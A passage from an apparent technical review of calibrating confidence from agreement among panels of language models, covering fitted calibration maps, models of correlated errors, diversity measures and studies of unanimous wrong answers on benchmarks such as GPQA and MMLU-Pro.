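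Beta calibration's curve can also bend in the wrong place. On a log-odds scale, the curve is roughly two straight pieces that meet at 0.5. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) shows a case where beta calibration misses a bend elsewhere in the true relationship. Most vote shares lie above 0.5, so a panel would mainly use one of the two pieces. With a five-member panel, beta calibration fits three numbers to four agreement levels, which is almost as many as the table needs.

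### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy never falls as agreement rises. It starts from the observed accuracy at each level and merges neighbouring levels that are in the wrong order, a procedure called pooling adjacent violators. The invented 500 questions need no merging, because accuracy already rises at every step, so isotonic regression would return the unsmoothed table. A smaller invented set of 100 questions shows the procedure at work:

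| Models that agree | Correct / questions | Observed accuracy | After pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 6/10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 of 5 | 13/16 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 4 of 5 | 17/22 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| 5 of 5 | 47/52 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Accuracy rises from two votes to three but falls from three to four. The procedure therefore combines the three-vote and four-vote levels into one group with 30 correct answers out of 38, an accuracy of 0.79. It then checks the new group against its neighbours. If the panel had been right on 8 of the 10 two-vote questions, the accuracy at that level would be 0.80, which is higher than 0.79, and all three levels would merge into one group with 38 correct out of 48.

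The fitted map has the lowest Brier score on the fitting questions of any map that never decreases. But this close fit means that with few questions, the steps follow chance variation. A top group with no errors gets a probability of exactly 1, and a bottom group with no correct answers gets 0. Practitioners therefore often limit the output range, as *Pinocchio* (2026) does by keeping probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99.

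Merging also erases differences in confidence between answers. In Shen's experiments with 200 fitting questions per task, isotonic regression reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases left only one. A user who wants to accept only the most reliable 30% of answers cannot pick them out if 60% of all answers share the top confidence level.

### Scaling-binning

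Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proposed a method that combines a curve with a table. It divides the resolved questions into three parts:

1. Fit a curve, such as Platt scaling, on the first part.
2. Run the second part through the curve and choose bins that each contain the same number of questions.
3. Run the third part through the curve and average the curve's values in each bin. Every later answer that falls into the bin gets this average as its confidence.

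An ordinary table averages the outcomes in each bin, which are all 0 or 1. Scaling-binning averages the curve's values, which lie much closer together within a bin, so it needs fewer questions for a stable average. To reach a calibration error of ε with B bins, a table needs on the order of B/ε² questions, while scaling-binning needs on the order of 1/ε² + B. For ten bins and a target error of 0.05, that is 4,000 questions versus 410, ignoring constants.

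The bins also let researchers measure the remaining error. A smooth curve can be too high in one half of a bin and too low in the other, and the errors cancel when the ECE averages over the bin. Kumar and colleagues found this with an image classifier after Platt scaling. Its calibration error seemed to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as large.

Scaling-binning needs a roughly correct curve and enough questions to divide into three sets. Otherwise, it gives poor values or wastes scarce data. It also needs scores that are spread out enough to form equal-sized bins, and votes often don't produce them. In the invented example, 260 of the 500 questions have g = 1, so four bins can't each hold a quarter of the questions.

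### When the table is enough

A five-member panel has only four usable agreement levels, since five different answers leave no plurality answer. The table assigns each level a probability, found by counting how often the plurality answer was correct at that level. A user can check each of these probabilities directly, whereas with a smooth curve, errors in opposite directions can cancel out and go unnoticed. With a few hundred resolved questions and no nearly empty rows, a smoothed table is the best default. If accuracy falls as agreement rises from one level to the next, merging those two rows is a sensible fix.

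Fitting a curve becomes more useful as the number of agreement levels grows. With 50 samples per question, 500 resolved questions leave an average of ten per level, and an accuracy of 0.8 measured on ten questions has a standard error of about 0.13. Often most questions have high agreement, so the lower levels would have even fewer. Platt scaling fits only two numbers, however many levels there are. It can also estimate the probability for a level that never occurred in the resolved set, although the accuracy of that estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

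A curve also makes it easier to include a second measure, such as the gap between the top two answers. The formula then becomes σ(A·g + C·gap + B). A table would need separate rows for 3–2 and 3–1–1 splits, which would divide the 80 three-vote questions in the example into two smaller groups.

### What fitting achieved on real panels

Huang and colleagues compared three of these maps on their panels, which had up to 20 members. They split 500 questions from each of five benchmarks into a training set for more complex methods (60%), a validation set for fitting the maps (20%), and a test set (20%). The two benchmarks not yet described are TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the ECE on each benchmark and the averages over all five.

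| | Raw vote share | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Scaling-binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.114 | 0.080 | 0.081 | 0.096 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.252 | 0.098 | 0.085 | 0.084 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.117 | 0.100 | 0.108 | 0.078 |
| GSM8K | 0.180 | 0.029 | 0.032 | 0.023 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.239 | 0.102 | 0.080 | 0.069 |
| Mean ECE | 0.180 | 0.082 | 0.077 | 0.070 |
| Mean Brier score | 0.190 | 0.148 | 0.149 | 0.150 |
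| Mean AUROC | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.717 | 0.726 |

All three maps cut the average calibration error by more than half. Each benchmark needs its own map, because the large raw errors on TruthfulQA and GSM8K went in opposite directions. Vote share was far too high on TruthfulQA, where the plurality answer was right on only 20% to 24% of the questions, and too low on GSM8K, where it was right on about 95%.

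Choosing among the three maps matters much less than fitting one at all. Scaling-binning has the lowest average ECE but the highest Brier score, while Platt scaling has the highest average ECE and the lowest Brier score. This pattern makes sense because binning averages away some calibration error but also removes differences between answers. The gaps are small given that each benchmark's test set has only 100 questions.

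Small samples probably also explain much of the remaining error. On MMLU-Pro, where accuracy was about 42%, the accuracy on 100 questions has a standard error of about 0.05, and the accuracy within a single bin is even less certain. The panels answered each question several times under different arrangements, but this did not increase the number of questions.

The AUROC stays close to 0.728 because these maps cannot reorder answers, which Shen proves for any strictly increasing map. Isotonic regression and scaling-binning change the AUROC slightly because they can create ties between answers. Improving the ranking requires other information, such as the links between panel members that Huang and colleagues use in their own graph-based method.

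Another approach was to ask a language model to read all the panel's answers and estimate the probability that the plurality answer was right. Three versions of this approach had average ECEs of 0.225 to 0.238, which is worse than raw vote share and much worse than a simple count with a fitted map. On TruthfulQA, all three had an ECE above 0.5.

*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) found a similarly small difference between methods when calibrating individual models' confidence scores. For each of the ten combinations of model and confidence score tested on its Formality dataset, the Brier scores after Platt scaling, beta calibration and isotonic regression were within 0.007 of one another. Temperature scaling had the highest ECE of the four methods in nine of the ten. With the other three methods, the ECE for DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 0.290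 to between 0.041 and 0.044, but the Brier score was still about 0.25, which is the score for always predicting 50%.

### Building the resolved set

When the data are split for fitting and testing, all runs of a question must go in the same part. Otherwise, the test partly measures how well the map fits questions that were used to fit it. Huang and colleagues kept runs of the same question together even when the panel members interacted differently from run to run. A dataset's row count can also greatly overstate the number of questions it covers. Ding's data contain 5,300 rows, each summarising 50 samples, but only 394 different questions.

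When questions are scarce, cross-validation makes better use of them than a single split. A user with 500 questions can fit the map on 400, test it on the other 100, and repeat this with a different 100 each time until every question has been tested once. The user can then fit the final map on all 500 and use the combined test results to estimate its error.

The resolved set should also record how the panel produced its answers, including the exact model versions. Ding could not recover the versions used for the main results and had to repeat part of the comparison with dated versions. Without this information, nobody can tell later whether a map was fitted to the same panel it is being applied to.

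#### Wrong answer keys

Errors in the answer key distort measured accuracy most at high agreement, where real mistakes are rare. If 10 of the 26 unanimous errors in the invented example were mistakes in the key, the true accuracy at that level would be 0.938 instead of 0.900. Automatic grading also introduces errors. In *Graph-Based Confidence Calibration for Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) labelled an answer correct when its wording overlapped enough with the reference answer. This makes it practical to label thousands of questions, but it can reject a correct paraphrase or accept a wrong answer that differs by one important word.

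Checking the unanimous errors by hand is a good use of limited time, as Liu's review of six such cases on GPQA showed. But checking the errors alone can only raise the measured accuracy, so a fair check also includes a random sample of the answers that the answer key marked right.

The order of the answer options can also distort the map. In the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the correct option came first in all 817 questions. A panel of models that always chose the first option would have been unanimous and scored 100%. A map fitted to their answers would have assigned a high probability of correctness to agreement that came only from a shared habit. After Shen shuffled the options, always choosing the first one scored 24.8%.

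#### Questions the models have already seen

Training data can include public benchmarks. A panel may then agree on the right answer because its models have memorised it, and the map will give probabilities that are too high for new questions. Suppose the models had memorised 100 of the 260 unanimous questions in the example and got all of them right. They would have been right on 134 of the other 160, an accuracy of 0.84 instead of 0.90. Using private questions, or questions written after the models finished training, reduces this risk. The questions should also resemble those the panel will be used to answer, since a map fitted without memorised questions may still not transfer to other subjects.

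#### Selective labelling

People often label only some of the questions a system has answered. Labelling extra questions with low agreement does not bias a table, because each row still shows how often answers at that level are right. The table is biased if, among answers at the same level, the chance of being labelled depends on whether the answer is right. For example, if users report every wrong unanimous answer but a reviewer checks only half of the right ones, the labelled set would contain 26 wrong answers and 117 right ones, and the measured accuracy would drop from 0.90 to 0.82. If the reviewer knows that each right answer had a one-in-two chance of being checked, counting each labelled right answer twice removes the bias. If nobody knows how the questions were chosen, a random sample is safer.

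Using scores to choose which questions to label can reduce the number of labels needed. In *Label with Confidence*, Hovsepian, Liu and Murugesan (2024) tested this at Amazon on 12 tasks in which a version of Llama-2-7B decided whether a product belonged to a category. They calibrated the model's scores for "yes" and "no", not agreement among several models. They first fitted a rough map on similar tasks that already had labels, then favoured items whose raw scores this map changed most, since those scores seemed to need the most correction. They chose items by their scores and not by whether the answers were right, so the method avoided the bias in the example above.

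The average calibration error was 0.070 before fitting. With 100 labels per task, it fell to 0.042 when the researchers chose items at random and to 0.038 with their best selection method. The number of labels mattered more than the selection method. With only 10 labels, every combination of selection and fitting method made calibration worse, with errors from 0.098 to 0.123. With 20 labels, only two of the six combinations improved on the raw scores, but with 50 all six did.

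## Predicting what agreement is worth from how errors overlap

Counting right and wrong answers at each level of agreement works only with enough questions with known answers at that level. Another approach is to calculate the probability that an agreed answer is right from the models' accuracy and how much their errors overlap. Assuming that the models err independently makes the calculation easy, but the resulting probabilities are far too high because the errors are correlated.

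### Five independent models

Suppose five models answer a question with four options. Each model is right 80% of the time, and its errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, so it picks any particular wrong option with probability 0.2/3, or about 0.067. Before the vote, every option is equally likely to be correct. All five models choose A.

Bayes' rule compares how likely this vote is under each possible truth. A model chooses A with probability 0.8 if A is correct and 0.067 if B is correct, so one vote for A multiplies the odds of A against B by 12. If the errors are independent, five votes multiply those odds by 12⁵, or 248,832. The same holds for C and D, which gives

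P(A correct | five votes for A) = 12⁵ / (12⁵ + 3) ≈ 0.99999

Only about one unanimous answer in 83,000 would be wrong. Split votes would also be strong evidence. The leading answer would have a 0.92 probability of being correct in a 3–2 split and 0.99 in a 3–1–1 split, although g is 0.6 in both.

Real panels fall far short of this. In Liu's experiment, at least 15% of the unanimous answers on GPQA were wrong. The faulty step is multiplying the five votes together, which is valid only if, given the correct answer, one model's vote doesn't help predict another's.

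### Why separate work does not give independent errors

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that larger groups make more reliable majority decisions if all voters err independently and have the same chance of being right, above one half. The chance of a correct majority approaches 1 as the group grows. With more than two options, the correct answer only needs to be more popular than each wrong one.

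The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why these assumptions rarely hold. Voters who never communicate can still share evidence, concepts and methods, and whatever misleads one is likely to mislead others. Language models on a panel may answer separately, but they were trained on much of the same text.

One possible repair is to consider only cases where the shared influences are the same, such as questions with the same kind of tempting wrong answer. Errors may well be independent within such a set. But the voters may also be right less than half the time there, and a large majority will then almost certainly be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem that allows for this. As the number of voters grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the share of cases in which the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the share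 in which they favour neither side, so adding voters does not help where the circumstances favour the wrong answer.

Software engineers faced the same problem when they tried to make critical systems safer by taking a majority vote among separately written programs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that such programs fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. In their example, two coins are tossed under the same randomly chosen condition, and each has a 0.4 chance of tails under one condition and a 0.6 chance under the other. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability (0.4² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if they were independent.

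The difference between assuming independent failures and allowing for varying difficulty grows with more programs and rarer failures. In one hypothetical case, each program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and the target is a system that fails less than once in a billion. Five programs would be enough if their failures were independent, but 17 are needed when difficulty varies across inputs. The review *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes the assumption of independent failures as untenable.

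### A formula for unanimous answers

Eckhardt and Lee's model treats all joint failures alike, whether or not the programs give the same wrong output. For a panel of language models the difference is essential, because wrong models agree only when they make the same mistake. Liu's model therefore combines the error correlation ρ with a second number, s, the probability that a wrong model gives the wrong answer that other wrong models also tend to give. The model works as follows:

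1. Each question has a probability p that a model will answer it correctly. This probability varies from question to question according to a Beta distribution whose mean is a, the models' average accuracy.
2. Each of the M models is right with probability p, independently of the others.
3. A wrong model gives the common wrong answer with probability s. Otherwise it gives a wrong answer that no other model gives.

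The Beta distribution has parameters ak and (1 − a)k, where a smaller k means that difficulty varies more. Its variance is a(1 − a)/(k + 1). Since the models err independently once p is fixed, the covariance between two models' errors is simply the variance of p. Dividing by a(1 − a), the variance of one model's right-or-wrong marks, gives the error correlation:

ρ = 1/(k + 1), so k = 1/ρ − 1

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same relation for votes among several lines of reasoning.

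On a question with a given p, all M models are right with probability p^M. The average over all questions is

E[p^M] = (ak)/k × (ak + 1)/(k + 1) × … × (ak + M − 1)/(k + M − 1)

For the panel to be unanimous and wrong, all M models must be wrong and all must give the common wrong answer. The probability of this is the shared-error floor, the share of all questions on which the whole panel gives the same wrong answer:

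Floor = s^M · E[(1 − p)^M]

E[(1 − p)^M] is the same product as before, with (1 − a)k in place of ak. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a unanimous answer is correct:

P(correct | unanimous) = E[p^M] / (E[p^M] + s^M · E[(1 − p)^M])

Take four models with an average accuracy of 0.7 and an error correlation of 0.47, the average that Liu measured for models from different developers. Then k = 1.128, ak = 0.789 and (1 − a)k = 0.338, so

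E[p⁴] = 0.700 × 0.841 × 0.892 × 0.918 = 0.482

E[(1 − p)⁴] = 0.300 × 0.629 × 0.748 × 0.809 = 0.114

If s = 0.5, the floor is 0.5⁴ × 0.114 = 0.007, and a unanimous answer is correct with probability 0.482/(0.482 + 0.007) = 0.985. If s = 1, meaning that all wrong models give the same answer, the floor is 0.114 and the probability drops to 0.809. The table also includes the cases of independent errors and a correlation of 0.68, the average for repeated samples from one model.

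| Error correlation ρ | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.998 | 0.986 | 0.967 |
| 0.47 | 0.985 | 0.912 | 0.809 |
| 0.68 | 0.980 | 0.884 | 0.758 |

Raising ρ from 0 to 0.47 doubles the chance that all four models are right, from 0.240 to 0.482, but multiplies the chance that all four are wrong by 14. How much harm this does depends on s, because the panel is not unanimous when the models are all wrong but give different answers.

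On some subjects, s may be close to 1. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. With s = 0.87, a unanimous answer in the example above would be correct with probability 0.88.

Adding models lowers the floor, but the proportional reduction depends on s. Going from four models to eight would cut the floor from 0.7% of questions to 0.03% if s = 0.5, but only from 11.4% to 6.8% if s = 1.

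Even in a huge panel, the plurality answer can still often be wrong. The correct answer gets a share p of the votes and the common wrong answer gets (1 − p)s, so the wrong answer wins whenever p is below s/(1 + s). In the example, this happens on 18% of questions if s = 0.5 and 27% if s = 1, compared with an error rate of 30% for a single model. *Odds Law* (2026) similarly proves that, as the panel grows, the error rate of a majority vote between two answers approaches the share of cases in which p is below one half. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) replaces the Beta distribution with a hidden, normally distributed factor that affects all the models, and also finds that the error rate approaches a limit above zero for any positive correlation.

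### How well the formula predicts real panels

Liu tested the model on a panel of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. For each benchmark he measured a, ρ and the distribution of wrong answers, calculated the panel's accuracy and floor, and compared the results with the observed values. OlympiadBench contains olympiad-level mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | Floor, observed | Floor, predicted | Accuracy, observed | Accuracy, predicted |
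|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.143 | 0.155 | 0.458 | 0.461 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.040 | 0.022 | 0.734 | 0.759 |
| GPQA | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.369 | 0.381 |
| GSM8K | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.973 | 0.975 |
| MATH-500 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.959 |
| AIME-2024 | 0.000 | 0.011 | 0.700 | 0.756 |
| AIME-2025 | 0.000 | 0.016 | 0.433 | 0.531 |

The mean absolute error is 0.028 for accuracy and 0.009 for the floor. This is a good fit for such a simple model, but the predicted accuracy is too high on all seven benchmarks. This must be partly because the formula treats ties generously. The zero floors on AIME are weak evidence either way, since a floor of 1% would produce only 0.3 unanimous errors on average in 30 questions.

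The predictions in the table include a correction for questions with several popular wrong answers. With a single s, the formula predicted a floor of 0.411 on MMLU-Pro, almost three times the observed value. Liu attributes this overestimate to ten-option questions, where wrong models often split among a few wrong options. The corrected formula replaces s^M with s₁^M + s₂^M + …, where s₁ is the share of wrong answers that fall on the most popular wrong option, s₂ the share on the next, and so on. This lowered the mean error in the predicted floor across all benchmarks from 0.046 to 0.009.

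On MMLU-Pro, the prediction improved mainly because the leading share fell from about 0.96 to 0.75, and with four models the formula raises that share to the fourth power. The 0.96 is the value of the single s implied by the two predictions. The additional wrong answers cannot explain most of the improvement because they add so little to the sum. The measured shares are 0.75, 0.21 and 0.04, so the first contributes 0.75⁴ = 0.316, the second 0.002 and the third almost nothing.

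Liu also predicted each benchmark's accuracy using its own a and ρ but the average wrong-answer shares from the other six benchmarks. The mean error was 0.024, slightly lower than with the benchmark's own shares, so the shares seem to matter little for predicting accuracy. But they matter greatly for the floor, which this test did not cover. The leading share was 0.49 on GPQA and 0.94 on GSM8K, and using the GSM8K shares on GPQA would raise the predicted floor from 0.03 to almost 0.4.

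The formula also worked fairly well for a stronger panel, in which Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K2-Thinking replaced DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5. After measuring the new panel's inputs, Liu found mean errors of 0.036 for accuracy and 0.014 for the floor across six benchmarks.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) compared predictions of panels' results with and without the assumption that models err independently. The data were 174,384 votes by 28 models on four benchmarks whose questions have two possible answers. Predictions that let errors overlap to different degrees depending on which answer is correct explained 96.7% of the variation in the results, compared with 84.0% for predictions that assumed independence. Assuming independence was therefore enough to explain most of the differences between panels, but that is much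 easier than estimating how rarely a unanimous panel is wrong.

### What the formula needs and what it leaves out

#### Labelled questions

Measuring a, ρ and s requires an answer key. Liu recommends a few hundred labelled questions from the relevant subject. The 90% interval for predicted accuracy was 0.944 to 0.971 with 500 questions from MATH-500, and 0.333 to 0.429 with 198 from GPQA. The same questions could also provide a table of observed accuracy, which requires fewer assumptions. The formula is more useful for planning, such as estimating what a fifth model would add, or for panels with too few unanimous errors to count.

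Estimating error rates without labels is risky because judgments that repeat the same mistake look much like judgments that are reliably right. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimated the error rates of repeated AI judgments from the judgments alone, then checked the estimates against human labels. A model that assumed independence underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings, with a median shortfall of 0.31. A beta-binomial model, which allows for correlation in the same way as Liu's, underestimated it in 26 of the 42, and its median error was 0.13.

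#### Estimating s from a small panel

Liu defines s as the share of wrong answers that match the most common wrong answer to their question. In a small panel, s can be misleading because a lone wrong answer counts as the most common one. Suppose exactly one of four models is wrong on each of 100 questions, and two are wrong on each of another 20 but give different answers. No two models make the same mistake, yet 120 of the 140 wrong answers count as the most common for their question, so s = 0.86.

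Counting pairs of models avoids this. Under the model's assumptions, two wrong models give the same answer with probability s², so s can be estimated as the square root of the share of matching answers among pairs where both models are wrong. In the example, this correctly gives zero. But accurate panels produce few such pairs.

A single s also hides differences between questions. If all wrong models give the same answer on half the questions and different answers on the rest, half the pairs of wrong answers match, so s is about 0.71. For four models, s⁴ is 0.25, but the true chance that four wrong models all agree is 0.5, so the formula would predict only half the actual floor.

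#### One number for difficulty

The model assumes that all panel members have the same chance of answering a question correctly and that only the question's difficulty links their errors. Real AI models have different strengths, and some have closely related origins. Liu considers the single difficulty variable a poor approximation on the hardest sets. The largest errors in predicted accuracy are indeed on the AIME sets, although they are also the smallest sets.

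The Beta shape is also an assumption, and a and ρ alone cannot confirm it. Suppose all the models fail on the same 16.8% of questions and each has a 0.841 chance of answering any other question correctly. Average accuracy is still 0.7 and the error correlation 0.47, as in the worked example. With s = 1, however, the floor is 16.8% instead of 11.4%, and a unanimous answer is right 71% of the time instead of 81%. Eckhardt and Lee had already doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how failures coincide.

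*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a way to check whether difficulty explains the overlap. The method sorts items into three levels of difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed about them, and measures how often each model gives each answer at each level. A simulation then draws the models' votes independently from these rates, 10,000 times per item. If the real panel's accuracy is lower than the simulated accuracy, its errors overlap more than these levels of difficulty can explain.

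### Measures of diversity often measure accuracy

Choosing a diverse panel may limit how much overlapping errors reduce the value of agreement. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Kim (2026) tested whether five common diversity measures identify panels that benefit from voting. Kim evaluated all 31,900 panels of two to four models from a pool of 30 on MMLU-Pro, then repeated the analysis with 29 models on TruthfulQA. A panel's gain was defined as the accuracy of its majority vote minus that of its best member.

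On both benchmarks, other members of every panel were right on some questions its best member got wrong. Yet on MMLU-Pro, the majority vote beat the best member in only 10% of three-model panels. Choosing the best member on half of the questions and testing on the other half, which is closer to what a user can do, raised that share to 19%. Similarly, on the Colombian law benchmark, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best model's 90.5%.

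The table shows how each measure correlated with gain among the three-model panels on MMLU-Pro. The last column adjusts for the best member's accuracy and the panel's average accuracy. For all but the last measure, Kim averaged the results over pairs of panel members.

| Measure | What it captures | Correlation with gain | After adjusting for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict diversity | At least one of two models is wrong | −0.65 | +0.34 |
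| Disagreement | Exactly one of two models is wrong | −0.67 | +0.29 |
| Double fault | Both models are wrong | −0.45 | −0.43 |
| Error overlap | Questions both get wrong, as a share of those at least one gets wrong | +0.54 | −0.23 |
| Focal diversity | How rarely other members fail when one does | −0.54 | +0.05 |

Without the adjustment, diversity seems to do harm and overlapping errors seem to help, mainly because weak models are wrong more often and so have more chances to disagree. Ranking the panels by strict diversity gave almost the same order as ranking them by average error rate, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Choosing the panel with the highest strict diversity would therefore mostly mean choosing inaccurate models.

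The adjustment reverses the sign of the correlations for strict diversity and disagreement, but the new signs are unreliable. With a more flexible adjustment, the correlation for strict diversity fell from 0.34 to 0.09. Only the correlation for double fault kept the same sign throughout. At similar accuracy, panels whose members were more often wrong together gained less from voting.

For any two models, these quantities obey an exact rule:

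1 − average accuracy = double fault + ½ × disagreement

Suppose both models are right on 70 of 100 questions, exactly one is right on 20, and neither is right on 10. Their average accuracy is 0.80, and their average error rate of 0.20 is the joint error rate (0.10) plus half the disagreement rate (0.10). At a fixed average accuracy, more disagreement means fewer joint errors, and either measure can be calculated from the other. In Liu's model, the joint error rate, or double fault, is (1 − a)² + ρa(1 − a), where a is accuracy and ρ is the error correlation, so at a fixed accuracy it depends only on ρ. Consistent with this, Liu's experiments with panels of two to five models found that lower error correlation went with a larger gain over the best member, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.66 depending on the benchmark.

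The double-fault result helps only modestly in choosing panels. Kim's main analysis kept only the 356 of 500 questions on which software could read an answer from all 30 models, and these were easier than the rest. On hard questions the adjusted correlation weakened to about −0.2, and in a smaller pool of Chinese models it was close to zero. Double fault was also a poor predictor of which three-model panels would beat their best member, with an AUROC of 0.60. Kim recommends comparing any proposed panel with its strongest member on questions not used to choose the panel.

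## When every model gives the same wrong answer

Vote counts cannot distinguish a unanimous wrong answer from a unanimous right one, so the error rate among unanimous answers can only be measured on questions with known answers. That rate limits the confidence a calibration map can assign to full agreement. For one panel of four models, it ranged from under 1% on competition mathematics to 30% on a test of expert knowledge, although grading problems may account for part of the higher figure.

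### Unanimous answers in a four-model panel

The table shows how often unanimous answers were right in Liu's main panel. The 95% intervals use Wilson's formula, which suits small samples. The two AIME sets share a row because they are so small.

| Benchmark | Accuracy on all questions | Unanimous answers | Accuracy when unanimous | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-2024 and AIME-2025 | 56.7% | 16 of 60 | 100% | 81–100% |
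| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 425 of 500 | 99.5% | 98–100% |
| GSM8K | 97.3% | 1,233 of 1,319 | 98.5% | 98–99% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 360 of 674 | 92.5% | 89–95% |
| GPQA | 36.9% | 26 of 198 | 76.9% | 58–89% |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 480 of 1,000 | 70.2% | 66–74% |

GPQA had only 26 unanimous answers, so its interval is wide. Unanimous answers there could be correct only slightly more than half the time, or almost as often as on OlympiadBench. The MMLU-Pro figure, 143 wrong answers out of 480, is much more precise.

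Even when unanimous answers are very reliable, they can account for a large share of a panel's mistakes. On GSM8K, the panel made only about 36 mistakes, but about 18 of them were unanimous. A reviewer who checked only the split votes would have missed about half of the mistakes.

The panel's overall accuracy on GPQA, 36.9%, is suspiciously low. Ding measured 63% for one of its members, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 48 GPQA questions. Liu says the test was graded by option letter, but the panel answers he quotes are free text. He also divides the wrong answers to a question into as many as four groups, although a four-option question has only three wrong options. The models therefore probably wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list. That makes the questions harder, and a strict comparison with the answer key can reject a correct answer.

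MMLU-Pro may have a similar problem. The panel's 45.8% is barely above the roughly 42% for Huang and colleagues' panels of much smaller models. Unanimous answers on both tests could be more accurate than the table suggests.

### The six GPQA cases

Two of the six unanimous answers that the grader marked wrong were the formatting mismatches mentioned earlier. Counting those two as correct raises the accuracy to 85%, with a 95% interval from 66% to 94%.

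Liu counts the other four as real errors:

- **Enthalpy of formation.** All four models answered 1900 kJ/mol, and the key gives 11.44 kJ/g. These figures express the same quantity per mole and per gram, so the answer is wrong only if the question called for a value per gram.
- **An absorption line from a distant source.** The models linked the line to the 21 cm line of hydrogen and answered accordingly. The key names the cold atomic gas between the stars. Atomic hydrogen produces the 21 cm line, so the two answers may be closer than the grade implies.
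- **A synchrocyclotron, a type of particle accelerator.** The models calculated 2500 revolutions and the key gives 3536. The key is larger by a factor of √2, which suggests that the models all made the same modelling assumption, not the same slip in arithmetic.
- **A fluorinated compound.** The models identified the right product but left out the labels for its three-dimensional arrangement, which the key requires.

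Chance cannot plausibly explain why four models all answered 2500. But the errors in these cases seem to come from shared conventions about how to set up or report an answer more than from shared ignorance of science. At least two of the cases also depend on the free-text format, since a model choosing from a list could not leave out a label. These cases are therefore weak evidence about how often a panel would be unanimously wrong on the multiple-choice version.

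### When one model keeps repeating a wrong answer

Agreement among samples from one model is a weaker test than agreement among different models, but there is far more data on it. Ding's audit, published in July 2026, used 265,000 samples collected by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. Each participant wrote their own prompts for a set of questions from GPQA Diamond and AIME and drew 50 samples per question. They used three sizes of GPT-4.1, and one comparison tested the effect of asking the middle size to reason in steps. The question sets overlapped, so an average of 2.5 people ran each question under the same conditions.

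This overlap shows whether a confident mistake depends on one person's prompt. Ding counts an answer as confidently wrong when agreement is at least 80% but no more than 30% of the samples are correct. With the full-size GPT-4.1, at least one person got such an answer on half of the GPQA questions, and everyone who ran the question got one on 28%. Many of the errors therefore recurred with new samples and a differently worded prompt.

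*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models on all 198 GPQA Diamond questions, with at least 64 samples per question, and found similar problems. The table combines its results with Ding's. "High agreement" means at least 80% for the GPT-4.1 and Claude models and at least 75% for the other two.

| Model | Answers with high agreement | Share of those that were wrong |
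|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, three groups of runs | 59–67% | 36–43% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning in steps | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 47% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18% | 71% |

Ding's 95% interval for the full-size GPT-4.1 is 40% to 56%. That model's answers agreed with one another more than GPT-4.1 mini's did, but were no more accurate. Claude Opus 4.7's answers also agreed with one another more than Claude Sonnet 4.6's did, but Opus was right on 58% of the questions and Sonnet on 63%. With only 48 questions, that difference in accuracy could easily be chance. Only 20% of Sonnet's high-agreement answers were wrong.

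For Llama-3-8B, accuracy showed no sign of rising with agreement, which it would have to do for agreement to be a useful confidence score. The plurality answer was right on 30% of the questions with agreement below one half, 33% of those between one half and three quarters, and 29% of those above three quarters. The top group has only 35 questions, so the small drop means little. This model was barely better than guessing, with 27% of its single answers correct.

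Bahuguna also explains how voting can raise overall accuracy while lowering accuracy on most questions. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, and other answers otherwise. A vote over 64 samples is right only about 3% of the time, because the common wrong answer almost always wins. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 66% for Llama-3-8B. Overall accuracy still rose, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because the gains on the other questions were larger.

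The probability that the model assigned to its chosen letter also did not help identify which samples to trust. Even when a Qwen2.5-7B sample disagreed with the plurality, the model typically favored its chosen letter over the next option by odds of several hundred million to one. The reasoning before the letter had apparently already determined the answer. Within a question, correct samples were no more likely than wrong ones to show a very large margin over the next option.

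### Stable preferences and dependence between samples

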